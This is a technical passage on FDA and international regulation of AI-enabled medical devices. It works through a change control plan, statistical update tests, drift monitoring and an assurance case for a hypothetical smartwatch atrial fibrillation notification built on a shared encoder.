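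A predetermined change control plan has three parts. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the earlier version of the guidance, explains them in detail. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol gives the methods and acceptance criteria for each change, covering data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect and their effect on the device's other functions. For a shared encoder, the effect on other functions is the most important part of the assessment.

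The changes have to be specific, testable and within the device's intended use. A plan that allowed "any better encoder" would probably fail, because nobody could assess its risks in advance. The hypothetical plan below, for an atrial fibrillation notification on a watch, is narrower.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Replace encoder version 1 with version 2 from the same supplier, with the same architecture and PPG input but more training data; refit the final layer |
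| Changes that need a new submission | A new type of input signal, detection of atrial flutter, or prediction of future atrial fibrillation |
| Locked test set | PPG with simultaneous ECG patches from 900 people at sites that supplied no training data: 300 with atrial fibrillation, 300 with frequent premature beats and 300 others |
| Sensitivity limit | The 95% confidence interval for the change from the original device must exclude a loss of 5 percentage points or more |
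| False notification limit | The interval must exclude a rise of 3 points or more among people with premature beats |
| Missing result limit | The share of people without a result may rise by at most 2 points, overall and in each skin tone band |
| Other functions | They stay on version 1 until each passes its own tests |
| Release | 20,000 watches for one month, then the rest |
| Rollback | Restore the old encoder, final layer and cut-off together |

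Both versions run on the same stored recordings, so the test compares them person by person. If b people are found only by the old version and c only by the new one, out of n people with atrial fibrillation, the change in sensitivity and its standard error are

change = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the old version finds 264 of the 300 people (88%) and the new one finds 261 (87%), with 12 found only by the old version and 9 only by the new. The change is −1.0 point with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the interval runs from −4.0 to +2.0 and the new version passes. With 100 people and the same proportions, the interval would extend down to −6.2 and the new version would fail. The maker therefore has to assemble a large enough test set before it needs to test an update.

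FDA's 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, because small losses can accumulate. If each update may lose up to 3 percentage points of sensitivity relative to the one before, sensitivity could fall from 88% to 76% over four updates that each pass.

Repeated use of the test set is another danger. If an encoder just bad enough to fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, a maker who tries ten such encoders has a 22% chance that at least one passes. Whoever holds the test data should therefore tell developers only whether a version passed, limit the number of attempts, and replace some recordings over time. If a version fails because of the change itself, the guidance asks the maker to record the failure and not release the version.

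A maker who departs from the plan will probably need a new submission. In one of FDA's examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, so the plan no longer covers the change. Replacing the ECG readers named in the protocol with an automated program could likewise put a change to the watch outside its plan.

During the staged release, the maker compares the 20,000 updated watches with 20,000 similar ones on the old version. If 0.3% of wearers normally get a notification each month, each group should produce about 60. A rule that restores the old version if the updated group gets more than 1.5 times as many notifications would trigger by chance about 1% of the time. It would usually catch a doubling but miss a rise of a quarter. It also can't detect missed cases, so the maker should set a limit on how far notifications can fall.

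Rolling back the encoder also requires restoring the final layer fitted to it, because a final layer fitted to version 1 gives meaningless results on features from version 2. A rule that combines readings over time, such as a notification that requires five irregular readings out of six, might also mix readings from both versions, so the software should discard the partial count whenever the encoder changes.

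Keeping the other functions on version 1 means the watch must store and run two encoders, which uses more battery. The maker should update all the functions at once only after each has passed its own limits, even though saving battery sooner may be tempting.

### Monitoring when true labels are scarce

The FDA warns in its draft lifecycle guidance that performance can degrade after release as patients, disease patterns or inputs change, and that users of highly automated devices may not notice. A smartwatch maker rarely learns whether a wearer had atrial fibrillation, so it must rely largely on indirect measures of performance.

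Input drift is a change in the signals the model receives. The maker can track pulse rate, signal quality, movement and pulse height before scaling, and compare their distributions with those at release. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 60% of recordings were good, 30% fair and 10% poor at release, and the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The population stability index is then 0.12. A convention from credit scoring is to investigate values above 0.1 and usually to act on values above 0.25. These cut-offs have no clinical basis, so the maker should test on its own recordings how much accuracy falls at each level of drift.

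Every result should be stored with the sensor model, firmware version and encoder version. If quality drops only on watches with new firmware, the cause is probably the firmware. If the results of several functions that share an encoder change on the same day, the likely causes are the encoder, its preprocessing or the sensor. A change in only one function probably comes from its final layer, its cut-off or its users.

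A fixed model can perform badly when its input changes. DeepECG did much worse on UK Biobank recordings without the researchers' signal preparation, and a monitor that tracks voltage ranges and interference could flag such a problem before any diagnosis is available. The cut-offs that Coppola and colleagues moved to a handheld device failed either by flagging almost everyone or by missing most cases. Staff would notice the first problem within a day, but with the second they could mistake the small number of alerts for good performance.

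The abstention rate, the share of recordings that get no result, can also barely change while accuracy falls sharply. This happened with the raw-signal network when Sološenko and colleagues simulated a shifting sensor. None of these studies followed a released product over time, so they show the effect of sudden changes but not how fast gradual drift occurs.

Alert rates have a similar weakness, because the rate can stay stable when missed cases and false alerts both increase. The table assumes that 1% of wearers have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation and uses a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99.3%, which are close to the results of Apple's 2021 study. Someone who gets no notification counts as a missed case if an ECG patch they wear afterwards detects atrial fibrillation.

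| Situation | Wearers notified | Notifications that are correct | Missed cases in 2,000 wearers without a notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1.57% | 56% | 2 |
| Sensitivity halves | 1.13% | 39% | 11 |
| Younger buyers, half as much atrial fibrillation | 1.14% | 39% | 1 |
| Sensitivity halves and the false notification rate rises from 0.7% to 1.14% | 1.57% | 28% | 11 |

In the last situation, the alert rate is the same as at release although the watch misses more than half the cases. Sending patches to a random sample of 100 notified wearers would reveal a problem, because the share of correct notifications has halved. But a younger group of customers could cause the same drop as a loss of sensitivity, and the maker can tell the two apart only by testing people who got no notification.

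ECG patches for 2,000 unflagged wearers are expensive, and some would miss intermittent atrial fibrillation. The maker can use fewer patches by sampling more heavily from wearers who scored just below the cut-off, then weighting the results by how common each score is. The sample still needs some people with low scores, because a model that has stopped recognising the arrhythmia may give its lowest scores to people who have it.

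Hospitals have an easier task because many monitored patients have ECGs for other reasons. Cardiologists can check a random sample of these ECGs each month, including those of patients for whom the software raised no alarm.

In a discussion paper, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists periodic benchmarking and clinician review of sampled cases among the monitoring methods under consideration, and adds that FDA has in practice been reluctant to make this trade. That reluctance is justified for a rhythm notification unless the maker commits to testing people who received no notification. The trade is more reasonable for a bedside alarm, because staff soon find out about most missed events.

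### The rules in late 2026

The FDA's guidance on change plans is final, but its lifecycle guidance is still a draft from January 2025. The agency put the final version on its second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Until then, makers can use the lifecycle draft to prepare submissions.

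FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which was open for comment until 19 October 2026, has less weight because it is for discussion only and proposes no change of policy. FDA has therefore set no special evidence requirement for foundation models as such, and a PPG product built on one faces the same review of its intended use, data and testing as other AI devices.

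In the European Union, AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The Act adds duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and monitoring, which were originally set to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. In the meantime, the existing Medical Device Regulation still requires makers to monitor products already on sale.

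Under the Act, changes that the maker specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which resembles the American change plan. The Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, such as shared encoders, to agree in writing to give the maker the information and technical access it needs. However, it exempts many components released under free and open-source licences, and several public PPG and ECG encoders may be exempt. Makers who use those encoders would then have to do the supplier's share of the work themselves.

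The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, and makers follow its medical device regulations. Stronger rules on monitoring after release took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, requiring makers to collect and review data on their devices in use and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA also tests regulatory approaches to AI devices in its AI Airlock programme. In 2023 it published principles on change plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. These call for plans that are limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users, but they don't give a British maker the legal permission that an FDA-authorised plan gives an American one.

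### An assurance case for one function

An assurance case sets out a claim about a product, with the argument and evidence for it. In England, the health service's DCB0129 standard already requires makers of health IT systems to produce a clinical safety case. The example below is for the invented watch.

In adults with no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, the watch notifies most people who have episodes lasting several hours and rarely notifies those who don't. Wearers who are notified record an ECG before a doctor decides on treatment.

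| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watch finds most people with long episodes | Tested against ECG patches worn at the same time | 264 of 300 people notified | **Partly missing:** most of the 300 already had a diagnosis |
| False notifications are rare | Tested in people likely to cause them | 600 people without atrial fibrillation, half with frequent premature beats | Held |
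| Accuracy is similar across skin tones | Results and missing results compared by measured skin tone | 25 people in the darkest band | **Missing:** enough people to compare |
| The test people were new to the encoder | Pre-training and test patients compared | Supplier's list of datasets | **Missing:** comparison of individual patients |
| An update cannot reach wearers untested | Version lock, change plan and daily replay of stored recordings | Authorised plan, checksums and test log | Held |
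| The maker would notice a loss of sensitivity | Patches for a random sample of wearers without notifications | None | **Missing** |
| Wearers act correctly on the result | Follow-up of people with and without notifications | Survey on understanding the message | **Missing:** observed behaviour |

The maker can ask the supplier for the patient comparison before launch, or make it unnecessary by testing on participants recruited after the encoder's training ended. If the darkest skin tone band still has too few participants, the label should say that accuracy for that group is unknown, and the study should continue. Sampling for missed cases can begin only after release, so the maker should commit to a starting date, a sample size and a sensitivity below which it will withdraw the feature.

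*Foundation models for cardiovascular diseases and medicine* (2026), a review, finds cardiovascular foundation models promising but unevenly validated, and calls for prospective clinical evaluation before routine use. A maker who adds a function to the same encoder should start a new table, because only the version lock and the supplier's records carry over. The maker needs new results on accuracy, skin tone and users' behaviour for that function.
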